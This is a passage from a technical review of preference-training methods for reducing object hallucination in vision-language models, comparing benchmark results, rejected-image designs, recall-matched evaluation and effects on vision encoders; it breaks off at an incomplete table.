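1. paired each image with its nearest neighbour in the dataset, as measured by CLIP;
2. had Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open VLM, write a detailed caption for each image;
3. sampled several answers from the model before training;
4. had DeepSeek-V3 sort the claims in those answers by whether they agreed with the caption, and write one answer from the claims that agreed and another from those that did not.

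In one example, the question is how the people in the picture know each other. The original image shows two men and a woman at a dining table, and its neighbour shows two men, a woman and a child at a different table. The two answers are similar in style but differ in many details, including the furniture and the bottles, so the model can tell them apart without detecting the child.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with three losses on the same data. HallusionBench, which the table includes, tests for visual illusions and for answers that follow language over the image:

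| Training | HallusionBench accuracy (%) | AMBER questions, accuracy (%) | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 71.8 | 2.26 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 71.3 | 2.44 | 12.9 |
| mDPO | 42.8 | 80.6 | 2.71 | 19.9 |
| SymMPO | 44.3 | 82.6 | 2.89 | 19.5 |

Comparing images helped the model answer questions. Most of the gain on AMBER came with mDPO, despite its flawed derivation, and SymMPO added two points. In long descriptions, however, standard DPO left the fewest hallucinated objects, and the 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that the captions missed fine details and so introduced errors into the training answers. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the DPO model learned from answers based on the same captions.

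In the ablations, the new pair term played a modest role. Removing it lowered accuracy on AMBER's questions by 0.9 points, while removing the anchor lowered it by 3.1. On MMHal-Bench, each new term seemed important, as scores were between 2.39 and 2.53 when any one was missing, but the benchmark has only 96 questions.

### IC-VCO: both images in one prompt

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, use another way to give both answers the same input, so that the partition function cancels. Their method, IC-VCO, puts both images into one prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The model is trained to prefer the answer that fits the named image, and naming the other image swaps the preferred and rejected answers. The order of the images is random, which prevents the model from always favouring one position.

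People usually ask a VLM about one image at a time, so IC-VCO also trains on single images with standard DPO. A further term transfers what the model learns from two-image prompts to single-image ones. Let p_multi be the probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one when both images are in the prompt, and p_single the same probability with one image. If p_multi is 0.9 and p_single is 0.6, the term pulls p_single towards 0.9. It applies only when p_multi is above 0.5 and higher than p_single, to avoid transferring a wrong or less confident judgement.

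During training, the model ranked the two answers correctly more often when it had both images. It was also 8.4 percentage points more accurate when the named image came second, but this bias was only 0.6 points in the single-image predictions.

Deng and colleagues compared six objectives on two open VLMs, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the correct answers, as in OPA-DPO. They then ran preference training with two sets of rejected images, one from an image generator and one made by editing the originals. The scores are averages over HallusionBench, AMBER's questions and three tests of visual perception:

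| Training | Interleave, generated images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, generated images | OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

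Before any of this training, the two models scored 59.14 and 62.46. IC-VCO came first in all four columns, beating the next best method by 0.26 to 1.24 points. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, about two thirds of the lead comes from one benchmark, BLINK. Several of BLINK's tasks involve more than one image, so training on two-image prompts may have helped there for reasons that have little to do with hallucination. IC-VCO was weaker on relations between objects. With edited images, it scored 70.5 on AMBER's relation questions, below the untrained model's 74.5. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because only 828 of their 19,453 edits changed a relation.

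### Does the mismatch matter in practice?

Deng and colleagues also tried to measure how much the mismatched partition functions lowered performance. They compared standard DPO, which uses one image and two answers, with a loss that uses only the image comparison. Training on the image comparison alone gave scores 1.97 points lower with generated images and 0.56 points lower with edited ones. They then introduced a mismatch into the two-image prompts by comparing the same answer under the instructions for the first and second images. This also lowered the score, but by less.

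The pattern fits the theory, since an edited image is very similar to its original, so the two partition functions should be close and the leftover term small. But the lower scores could also come from removing the comparison between answers. A model trained only to compare images never has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer about the same image, which is what the benchmarks mostly require.

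The comparison of six objectives suggests that the mismatch does little harm when the image term accompanies standard DPO. mDPO, which has the mismatch, and SymMPO, which does not, scored within 0.18 points of each other in all four columns, and each led in two. The comparison may understate the full SymMPO method's performance, because the version tested lacked its standard DPO term, which needs extra rejected answers.

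Removing the anchor lowered IC-VCO's score on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited images from 63.35 to 61.15, below both mDPO and SymMPO, which have anchors. Removing the term that links the two kinds of prompt lowered it only to 63.04. So in both SymMPO and IC-VCO, the anchor, which keeps the correct answer from losing probability, contributed at least as much as the repair to the theory.

### What should the rejected image look like?

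A useful rejected image makes the answer false and is otherwise like the original. The further it departs from this, the easier it is to reject for some irrelevant reason. Each common type allows a different shortcut:

| Rejected image | How it differs from the original | What a model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Black | All content is missing | Whether there is a picture at all |
| Crop | Only part of the scene remains | To reject fragments, even when the answer still fits |
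| Noise | Random grain covers the scene | To reject grainy images |
| Mask | Some patches are blank | To reject images with blank patches |
| Retrieved | It is another photograph of a similar scene | To notice any one of many differences |
| Generated | A generator has drawn a new scene from text | To recognise the generator's style |
| Object removal | One object is gone and background fills the gap | To recognise the filled area, or to check only for missing objects |
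| Local edit | One detail has changed | To recognise traces of editing |

How much a shortcut helps depends on the loss. mDPO uses the second image only as the rejected one, so a model can reduce the loss by treating every damaged image as a poor match for any answer. In SymMPO and IC-VCO, the second image has its own correct answer, so recognising that an image is artificial does not help unless the answers to artificial images have something in common.

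Liu and colleagues tried five types of image with both mDPO and SymMPO. Similar photographs, noisy images and generated images gave better results than black images or crops that kept a quarter of the original. The good results with noisy images suggest that the obvious shortcut they offer did limited harm, at least on these benchmarks. SymMPO outperformed mDPO with every type except black images, which have no meaningful correct answer.

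Several methods choose the second image more carefully. Re-Align, by Xing and colleagues, retrieves a photograph similar to the original. GPT-4o mini blanks out the words in a correct answer that refer to objects, attributes or relations, then fills the blanks using the retrieved photograph, which produces a wrong but natural answer. The same photograph serves as the rejected image. Adding the image comparison to DPO on these answer pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA from 66.3 to 68.1 and on MM-Vet from 30.9 to 32.1. POPE scores changed by at most half a point and fell slightly on the adversarial questions.

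*AdaViP* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates a rejected image by removing one important object from the picture. A chain of existing vision models lists the objects, locates them, traces their outlines and erases each one in turn, filling the gap with plausible background. CLIP then compares each version with the correct answer, and the version that matches it least becomes the rejected image. In a picture of someone playing with a frisbee, for example, the method removes only the frisbee. These image pairs teach the model that an object has to be present, but teach it little about colour or position.

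V-DPO (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces important objects in the image instead of erasing them. It combines these edited images with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens an input's influence by contrasting predictions made with and without it. CHiP uses noisy images, and its distinctive feature is that it compares answers as a whole, in segments and token by token, so that the loss can single out the wrong words.

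Deng and colleagues went furthest in matching the two images. They start with a correct answer and one with a hallucination. Where possible, an image editor changes the picture to make the hallucination true. For example, if the wrong answer mentions a fork, the editor might replace a plate with a fork. If the wrong answer contains no suitable error, the editor changes something that the correct answer mentions. A VLM plans the edit, changes only the affected words in the correct answer to fit the new picture, and then checks the result.

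About 91% of the attempts succeeded. CLIP similarity to the original averaged 94.7 for the edited images and 72.9 for the generated ones. Each edit took 14 seconds, so the whole set would take a little over three days on a single graphics processor. The edited pairs were harder to learn, as Deng and colleagues intended, and IC-VCO ranked fewer of them correctly during training.

Every objective did better with the edited images than with the generated ones, by 0.08 to 1.23 points. The gain may come partly from the text, because the answers in the edited set are also more closely matched. They differ by only a few words, and the loss singles those words out.

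### How much should the image comparison count?

Even a good rejected image can harm training if it gets too much weight. Lu and colleagues found that models learned to reject altered images faster than wrong answers. When both comparisons had equal weight, the easy one took over. They therefore put both into a single contest:

loss = −log( exp r₀ / (exp r₀ + exp r₁ + exp r₂) )

Here r₀ is the implicit reward of the correct answer with the original image, r₁ that of the wrong answer with the original image, and r₂ that of the correct answer with the altered image. The rejected combination with the higher reward gets more weight. If r₁ is 0 and r₂ is −2, for example, the wrong answer receives 88% of the downward push and the altered image 12%. The comparison still includes rewards for different images, so the partition functions do not cancel here either.

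On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B was 73.9% accurate before training and 64.8% after standard DPO. Adding an equally weighted image comparison reduced this to 51.8%, while the adaptive version reached 79.9%. During training, the weight of the image comparison dropped quickly and the wrong answers dominated the later steps. AdaViP also reduced the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucinated object from 52.2% to 6.3%, compared with 19.9% for DPO. (The paper's abstract describes this as a 93.7% reduction, but 93.7% is the share of responses without such an error. The reduction is 88%.)

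The sharp fall with equal weights is hard to reconcile with mDPO, which also adds its terms without adaptive weights yet usually beats DPO. The difference may be due to mDPO's anchor, which Lu and colleagues do not mention in their equally weighted version.

Another test found almost no benefit from mDPO itself. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the RLHF-V data with several objectives. Averaged over nine scores, mDPO improved on the original model by 0.22%, CHiP by 5.59% and standard DPO by 21.13%. These averages exaggerate the differences because they combine percentage changes from very different starting points. A single HallusionBench score, which DPO raised from 12.3 to 22.6, accounts for over nine of the 21 percentage points in DPO's average. But DPO also scored higher than mDPO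 on MMHal-Bench (3.29 to 2.99).

MISP-DPO uses three rejected images per example. A single rejected picture of a green apple might teach a model to check the colour of an apple, but not whether the fruit is a pear or the setting is a kitchen. MISP-DPO therefore selects COCO photographs that differ from the original in different ways, and trains the model to rank the original above all three. The average improvement was 30.09%. With three photographs chosen at random, it was 22.23%, hardly more than with standard DPO, so the choice of images seems to matter more than their number.

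Adding an image comparison to DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B clearly improved results on AMBER's questions in Liu and colleagues' test of mDPO, but greatly worsened them in Lu and colleagues' equally weighted version. The two groups used different preference pairs and different rejected images, either of which could help explain the disagreement.

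## Do tuned models hallucinate less, or mention less?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects, even if it sees the picture no better than before.

Suppose a picture shows a plate, a knife, a table, a glass and a napkin, and the model writes "a plate and a knife on a table, with a glass, a fork, a napkin and a candle". The fork and the candle are not in the picture, so two of the seven objects mentioned are hallucinated, a hallucination rate of 29%. If the model stops after "table", the rate drops to zero, but object coverage, or recall, also drops, from 100% to 60%. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of mentioned objects that are in the picture, falls from 83% to 75%.

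Stopping a caption early removes false objects because the doubtful ones tend to come last. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, found that VLMs describe smaller objects towards the end of a caption, where earlier studies had found the most hallucinations. Later words also depend more on text the model has already written. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene, but when the researchers hid its first sentence, which contained the word "several", the most likely number became four.

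Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, reduced hallucination without preference pairs by changing how fine-tuning teaches a model when to stop. Ordinarily, fine-tuning makes the model less likely to stop wherever the training text continues. If that text contains details the model cannot see, it learns to keep writing anyway. Yue and colleagues removed this penalty but still taught the model to stop where the training text ends. The average caption by LLaVA-1.5-7B shrank from 101 to 76 words, while CHAIR_i fell from 15.4% to 11.3% and recall from 77.1% to 74.3%.

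### Comparing models at equal recall

Lee tested how much of the benefit of preference training an untrained model can get by stopping earlier. The study covers four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which learned from an open model's judgements (RLAIF-V), the CHAIR metric (CHAIR-DPO), the model's own scores (CSR) and corrected descriptions (HA-DPO). Each model described the same 500 COCO images in detail:

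| Model | CHAIR_i (%) | Recall (%) | Object F1 (%) | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 2.8 | 84 |

All four tuned models hallucinated less and mentioned fewer of the objects present. None had a significantly higher F1 score than the original model. RLAIF-V came closest, with a gain of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.0. On a second set of 500 COCO images, its gain was 0.5 points. CSR scored 2.0 points lower than the original model on those images, a significant difference.

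F1 fixes the relative weight of missed and false objects, but users may weigh them differently, so Lee also compared the models at equal recall. A VLM ends its caption by generating an end-of-text token. Adding a constant b to this token's score at every step makes the model stop sooner. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, it stops at the first point where the most probable other token is at most e^b times as probable as the end-of-text token (about 20 times if b is 3). The text before that point stays the same, so a single set of ordinary captions shows where the model would stop for any positive b.

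For each tuned model, Lee used half of the images to find the b that gave the original LLaVA the same recall as the tuned model, then compared the two models' hallucination rates on the other half. Lee repeated this with several random splits.

To match RLAIF-V's recall, LLaVA had to stop early enough that its CHAIR_i fell from 14.4% to about 7.7%. RLAIF-V's own rate was 3.4%. Of its total advantage of 11.0 points, early stopping therefore reproduced 61%, and 4.3 points remained. The table shows each model's advantage over LLaVA in percentage points, first in total and then at equal recall:

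| Model | First COCO set | Second COCO set | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0, then 4.3 | 11.9, then 5.0 | 4.5, then 3.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5, then 2.4 | 11.8, then 4.6 | 4.4, then 1.6 |
| CSR | 8.9, then 1.3 | 9.6, then 2.5 | 3.1, then −0.1 |
| HA-DPO | 2.3, then −1.5 | 4.2, then 1.1 | 0.9, then −0.1 |

Early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain from RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR on the two COCO sets. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage at equal recall on any set.

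### What early stopping cannot reproduce

RLAIF-V's remaining advantage is still large. On both COCO sets, its rate of false mentions was less than half of LLaVA's at the same recall. On AMBER, early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain (confidence interval 6% to 37%). Its object coverage there fell only from 51.8% to 50.0%, while its share of false mentions fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. This is good evidence that preference training can do more than make a model mention fewer objects.

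Another test by Lee supports this view. Lee gave each tuned model LLaVA's captions and measured how training had changed the log-probability of the object words in them. RLAIF-V's training had lowered the log-probability of words for false objects by 4.2 nats more than that of words for real ones. With a different image in the prompt, the gap shrank to 0.85 nats, so most of it depended on the image. In the other three models, the gap was below 0.6 nats and no larger with the correct image than with the wrong one.

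CSR's remaining advantage is less convincing. CHAIR_i counts every mention, so a model can lower it by naming a correct object repeatedly. On the first COCO set, CSR's captions averaged 6.2 object mentions and LLaVA's averaged 4.3, at equal recall. Multiplying these counts by the hallucination rates gives about 0.34 false mentions per caption for CSR and 0.29 for LLaVA. CSR therefore had the lower rate because it made more correct mentions, even though it also made more false ones. The corresponding figures were 0.19 and 0.35 for RLAIF-V, and 0.23 and 0.26 for CHAIR-DPO.

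The original model may also do better with a different prompt than with early stopping. When Lee asked LLaVA to describe the images briefly, its CHAIR_i fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, while its recall fell only from 80.5% to 79.0%. This gave about the same hallucination rate as HA-DPO, with higher recall.

These results come from one base model, using greedy decoding and one prompt for detailed captions. Both COCO sets come from the same collection, and the comparison covers only the presence of objects, not their colours, numbers or relations.

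CHAIR also flags many hallucinations that are not errors. Feng, Tang and colleagues checked LLaVA-1.5's captions for 500 COCO images by hand and found that over 55% of CHAIR's flags were wrong. For instance, CHAIR had counted orange juice as an orange, and a statement that there were no cars as a mention of a car. In other cases the object was there but the human annotators had not mentioned it, such as a laptop's keyboard. Some of the measured improvement in tuned models may therefore come from leaving out true details.

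### Why matching length misses the effect

Researchers sometimes compare hallucination rates at equal caption length, because longer captions usually contain more errors. That comparison would have missed the loss of recall here. RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than LLaVA but names about a third fewer kinds of object. Early stopping reproduced only 0 to 24% of the four models' gains on COCO when Lee matched word count instead of recall. At equal recall, the tuned models' captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as LLaVA's.

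Making tuned models write more doesn't bring back most of the objects they left out, which suggests that stopping too soon isn't the only reason they leave objects out. Lee tested this by lowering the score of the end-of-text token, which makes stopping less likely. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost recall on COCO, and 17%, 24% and 8% on AMBER. Between 94% and 96% of the added object mentions on COCO were of objects the caption had already named. For example, after describing a couple with their cake, RLAIF-V added a sentence about what a lovely moment they were having with it.

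The test is weaker for RLAIF-V than for the others, because its captions grew by only about five words. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words and still gained almost no new objects. HA-DPO had lost much less recall and recovered 58% of that loss on COCO. So early stopping can reproduce much of the effect of preference training, but the first three models probably didn't learn to stop early. They seem to have learned to leave out certain objects regardless of caption length.

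### Putting the missing objects back

LLaVA's own captions name almost half of the objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss on COCO. Lee used this to restore some of them without further training:

1. The original and the tuned model each describe the image.
2. The method lists the kinds of object that only the original model mentions.
3. For each one, it looks up the probability that the original model gave to the first token of the object's name.
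4. If this probability is above a threshold, it adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the tuned model's caption.

In one picture, CHAIR-DPO's output included a person and a bicycle, and the method correctly added a handbag and a motorcycle. In a picture of a truck, RLAIF-V's output included none of the objects that COCO labels. The method added the truck, but also a car and a fire hydrant that were not there.

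Lee set the thresholds on the first COCO set and tested them on the second. Recall rose to 79.2–79.7%, close to LLaVA's 80.1%, but most of the hallucinations returned too. If each kind of object counts once per caption, 26.9% of the objects in LLaVA's captions were false. The rate was 7.6–12.2% for the three tuned models, and restoration raised it to 21.6–25.8%. According to the COCO labels, more than half of the added objects were false.

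A stricter threshold gave a better compromise. At a recall about halfway between those of the original and tuned models, 12.1% of the objects mentioned by RLAIF-V with restoration were false, compared with 17.5% for LLaVA stopped at the same recall. For CHAIR-DPO, the figures were 12.0% and 16.4%. CSR had no clear advantage. Restoration works best when the tuned model has a real advantage at equal recall, because it is then adding objects to captions that are already accurate.

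### The same caution in yes-or-no answers

A model can also be more cautious on POPE, where it answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. On the random set, LLaVA said "yes" to 40.6% of the questions and RLAIF-V to 33.5%. RLAIF-V was also less accurate, at 82.8% compared with 88.4% for LLaVA.

Lee then shifted LLaVA's preference between "yes" and "no" by a constant, so that it answered "yes" as often as each tuned model. The shifted model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the tuned model's in all 12 comparisons (four models on three sets of questions), and the two gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions. Most of the change in POPE accuracy therefore comes from a change in how often the models answer "yes".

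How more caution affects accuracy depends on the starting model. It helped MiniGPT-4, which had said "yes" to nearly everything, but hurt LLaVA-1.5, which already said "yes" too rarely. Lee therefore recommends reporting the share of "yes" answers alongside POPE accuracy.

### Methods that work without training

A similar pattern appears in methods that change how a model chooses words without changing its weights. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods on versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP with about seven billion parameters. They did not test preference training, so their study is parallel evidence rather than a replication of Lee's.

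Settings with less hallucination generally had lower recall. The correlation between the share of captions with a hallucination and recall was 0.73 on COCO, and the correlation between hallucination and coverage on AMBER was 0.70. Fazli and colleagues call this risk suppression, meaning that a model avoids false claims by making fewer claims about the image. CAAC and CEI were exceptions on COCO, where they lowered hallucination while preserving recall. VCD and M3ID made descriptions fuller but less accurate. No method improved both measures.

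Reducing hallucination did not reliably improve answers on other tasks. Fazli and colleagues tested models on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions can't be answered without the image. On its questions about fine visual detail, only two of the 18 combinations of method and model improved accuracy by more than one point, and most lowered it.

### When is it right to say less?

It is sensible for a model to leave out an object it cannot see clearly. The more harm an error does, the surer the model should be before mentioning an object. If a false object does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should mention any object that is more than 50% likely to be there. If a false object does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. A tuned model with lower recall may simply have a higher threshold, which could suit some users better.

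In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) contrast two users. A person with a visual impairment who uses a VLM to understand their surroundings may want few false statements, while someone generating captions to train another model may accept more errors for more detail. Even the first user could be harmed if the description leaves out an obstacle, so a low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a description safe to rely on.

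Preference training builds one compromise into the model's weights. Mañas and colleagues let the user choose the balance when the model writes its answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B proposes 30 versions of each sentence, and two scores determine which one it keeps. One score comes from a reward model that learned to detect hallucinations, mostly from existing preference data such as POVID and RLHF-V. The other estimates recall with an object detector. A weight w between 0 and 1 sets the importance of accuracy relative to recall:

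| Method | CHAIR_i on COCO (%) | Recall on COCO (%) | False mentions on AMBER (%) | Object coverage on AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 15.1 | 81.3 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
| w = 1 (accuracy only) | 4.5 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| w = 0.75 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 56.7 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 63.8 |
| w = 0 (recall only) | 24.2 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 64.3 |

With w at 0.25, CHAIR_i was about half its original value and recall did not fall. On AMBER, every setting except w = 0 improved both accuracy and coverage. LLaVA can therefore produce captions that are fuller and more accurate than its usual ones, although generating and scoring 30 versions of every sentence takes much more computation.

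### Training that rewards coverage

Many preference datasets don't reward recall. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced CHAIR-DPO, discards pairs of captions whose CHAIR_i scores are too similar to rank. A caption with three correct objects and one with seven both score zero if neither contains a false object, so the method discards the pair and the model isn't trained to prefer the second. If the longer caption also contains one false object, the shorter one becomes the chosen answer.

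One remedy is to score recall as well. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon et al., 2026) replaces CHAIR with an object F1 score as the reinforcement learning reward. It reports up to 41% less hallucination on COCO for InstructBLIP, an older VLM, while preserving object coverage.

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, compared the two goals separately. Their method, FeedQuill, splits descriptions into small factual statements, as RLAIF-V does, and has open VLMs check them. It builds two sets of preference pairs, one favouring the description with the higher share of correct statements and the other favouring the one with more statements. Each set trains its own reward model, and PPO then optimises the sum of the two rewards. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. DeCapBench, which the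 researchers also created, scores descriptions for both correctness and coverage of a detailed human reference:

| Reward | LLaVA-Bench | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 65.3 | 24.5 |
| Share of correct statements | 67.3 | 25.2 |
| Number of statements | 46.2 | 10.0 |
| Both | 76.0 | 34.5 |

Rewarding accuracy alone barely helped, and rewarding only quantity made results much worse. Rewarding both produced a large improvement, although the reward closely resembles how DeCapBench calculates scores. Ye, Zeng and colleagues also tested models trained on other groups' preference data. HA-DPO, POVID and CSR scored 22.5, 23.5 and 23.7 on DeCapBench, slightly below LLaVA without preference training, while RLAIF-V reached 28.2. This fits Lee's finding that RLAIF-V kept the largest advantage at equal recall.

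Two other studies found similar effects. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many questions about an image another model could answer from the caption alone. Training Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open VLM, only for correctness reduced this score from 50.2 to 40.5 on images containing text. Rewarding completeness as well raised it to 55.3, and the captions were still slightly more accurate than before training. But on charts, the correctness reward alone did not reduce the score.

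*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an F1 score for video captions of 38.4 with a reward for accuracy alone, 38.1 with a reward for recall alone and 41.4 with both. The combined reward also gave higher accuracy than the accuracy reward alone.

An explicit reward for recall may not always be necessary. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write correct, complete and fluent captions. Removing the reward for completeness lowered the combined score for correctness and coverage only from 52.0 to 51.8, compared with 43.3 before training. They also withheld the fluency reward from captions less than half as long as a reference caption. Without this minimum length, captions became about 40% shorter than the untrained model's, and the score fell to 39.4.

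A minimum length alone may not be enough, since RLAIF-V's captions are long and still name few objects. The accuracy reward in BalCapRL also counts only statements about things a person could point to in the picture. Without this rule, the model filled its captions with remarks about mood and composition, and the score fell to 39.2.

All these training methods use reinforcement learning. Lee suggests building each preference pair from two answers with similar recall, so that neither can be preferred merely because it mentions less.

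## Do tuned models see better?

Fewer false objects in a model's captions are weak evidence that it reads images better, because some of the improvement can come from naming fewer things. Better evidence comes from questions that require reading the picture accurately, such as which of two chairs is closer to the camera or what value a bar in a chart shows. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) used questions like these to compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning. They then examined the vision encoders separately to see how each kind of training had changed them.

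### DPO against supervised fine-tuning

Song and colleagues built their own VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models and encoders from SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP. The language models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the encoders had between 86 million and one billion. They first trained the projector alone, then trained every part of each model on 3.2 million examples.

One copy of each model then went through SFT and another through DPO, both on the same 20,000 images and questions. SFT used only the chosen answers, while DPO used the rejected ones too. The examples came from a public dataset that another group had built for a training method called MPO. Training updated all the parameters in both copies, including the encoder's.

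The table shows DPO's lead over SFT in percentage points, for the three-billion-parameter language model with SigLIP2-L/16, one of the middle-sized encoders. Each group averages four benchmarks:

| Type of question | DPO's lead | Benchmark with the largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| Text and charts | 4.2 | ChartQA (10.3) |
| Vision-centric | 2.4 | MMVP (5.4) |
| General | 0.6 | GQA (3.0) |
| Knowledge | 0.3 | None above 0.3 |

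On average, DPO helped most where the answer depends on fine visual detail, and made almost no difference on questions about science and mathematics. On three of the text and chart benchmarks, the DPO model led the comparison model by 1.8 to 2.7 points. Its lead on the vision-centric benchmarks came almost entirely from MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically, and from the part of CV-Bench that tests depth and distance. The two models tied on the part of CV-Bench that tests counting and spatial relations.

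### How much of the lead comes from SFT doing harm?

Song and colleagues do not report the models' scores just before the final stage, so DPO's lead could mean that DPO improved the model, SFT made it worse, or both.

Some of their other results suggest that SFT did some harm. They mixed in more training answers that were long or contained special markers for reasoning, which the models had rarely seen. The average score after SFT was 62.2 with no such answers in the data and 53.2 when they made up 80% of it, while DPO's score stayed stable. *VaPR* (2025) also reports that SFT on its preference data lowered the scores of LLaVA and Qwen models, while DPO on the same data raised them.

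The style of the training answers seems to explain most of the lead on charts. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison without the reasoning markers and with chosen answers of fewer than 60 words. For the three-billion-parameter model with a slightly larger encoder, DPO's lead on text and charts shrank from 3.3 points to 0.3. SFT on long explanations had probably taught the model a style poorly suited to ChartQA's short answers. DPO's lead on vision-centric questions remained, rising from 2.2 points to 2.5 in the same model and falling from 2.9 to 2.0 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

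DPO also had the advantage of training on two answers for every question. Song and colleagues reply that DPO with 3,000 examples beat SFT with 40,000, by 60.4 to 59.5 on average, so the amount of data can't explain the result. That settles the question of quantity, but rejected answers contain information about mistakes that more correct answers don't provide, so SFT might do better if it could use them too. SFT's learning rate was also five times as high as DPO's.

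More preference data did not always help. With the other settings fixed, DPO's average score rose slightly, from 61.0 with 20,000 pairs to 61.4 with 60,000, but fell to 54.7 with 150,000. Song and colleagues think settings suited to longer training would reduce this drop.

Like DPO, GRPO can outperform SFT. This reinforcement learning method scores several answers to a question relative to one another. When Song and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model scored 3.1 points higher on average than with SFT and 3.4 points higher on vision-centric questions, but one point lower on MMVP.

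### Changes in the vision encoder

Song and colleagues next tested the visual parts without the language model. They froze the encoder and projector and trained a linear classifier on their output to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 1.83 points higher after DPO than after SFT for one combination of encoder and language model, and 1.96 points higher for another (about 50.5% versus 48.5%). The size of the language model mattered more. An encoder trained through DPO with a seven-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher than one trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

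A second test measured how well the encoder's features capture where objects are. A small network used only those features to label each patch of an image with the kind of object it showed. The labels were more accurate with DPO than with SFT for all six encoders. For the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 also uses, the share of correctly labelled patches was 1.08 percentage points higher with DPO.

These gains are small, but they count against the idea that DPO teaches only an unconditional preference, which a model could learn without changing its encoder. The language model can still pick up cues in the wording while the encoder improves a little.

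A possible explanation lies in the training signal that reaches the encoder. For DPO, the signal is proportional to

∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)

where ∇ measures how a small change in the encoder's features would affect the log-probability of an answer. SFT has only the first term. Suppose both answers say that there are curtains on the window, but one calls them floral and the other white. The parts of the signal that come from the shared words largely cancel, and what remains concerns the pattern of the curtains.

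Song and colleagues mapped this signal onto images with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions where the gradient is large. In their examples, DPO's signal was concentrated on the region the question asked about, while SFT's was more scattered. When the prompt asked for a description of the whole photo, both signals spread across the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues had argued in the P²-DPO paper that the visual effects of two similar answers mostly cancel. The maps suggest that the remainder can still be useful. However, the maps cover only a handful of images, each from a separate training run on that single example, and the encoder may not learn the right thing even from a focused signal.

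It is unclear how far any of this applies to the hallucination studies, because many freeze the encoder or train only adapters (small added modules). LLaVA-RLHF, for instance, kept its encoder frozen, so any improvement had to come from the parts that use the encoder's output. Most of the room for improvement may be in those parts, since in Chandhok and colleagues' probes of LLaVA-1.5, the encoder's features often held information that the written answers did not reflect.

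### PIVOT: reusing the improved encoder

If DPO improves an encoder, the encoder should also help a language model that took no part in its training. Song and colleagues tested this with a recipe they call PIVOT (Preference-Instructed Vision OpTimization):

1. Attach an existing encoder to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.
2. Train both on about three million examples, and then with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs.
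3. Detach the encoder and freeze it.
4. Connect it to a fresh language model, and train the new model's remaining parts on 737,000 examples.

The table gives the new model's average score on the 16 benchmarks. In the middle column, the encoder went through the same steps with SFT in place of DPO:

| Encoder | Original | With SFT | With DPO (PIVOT) |
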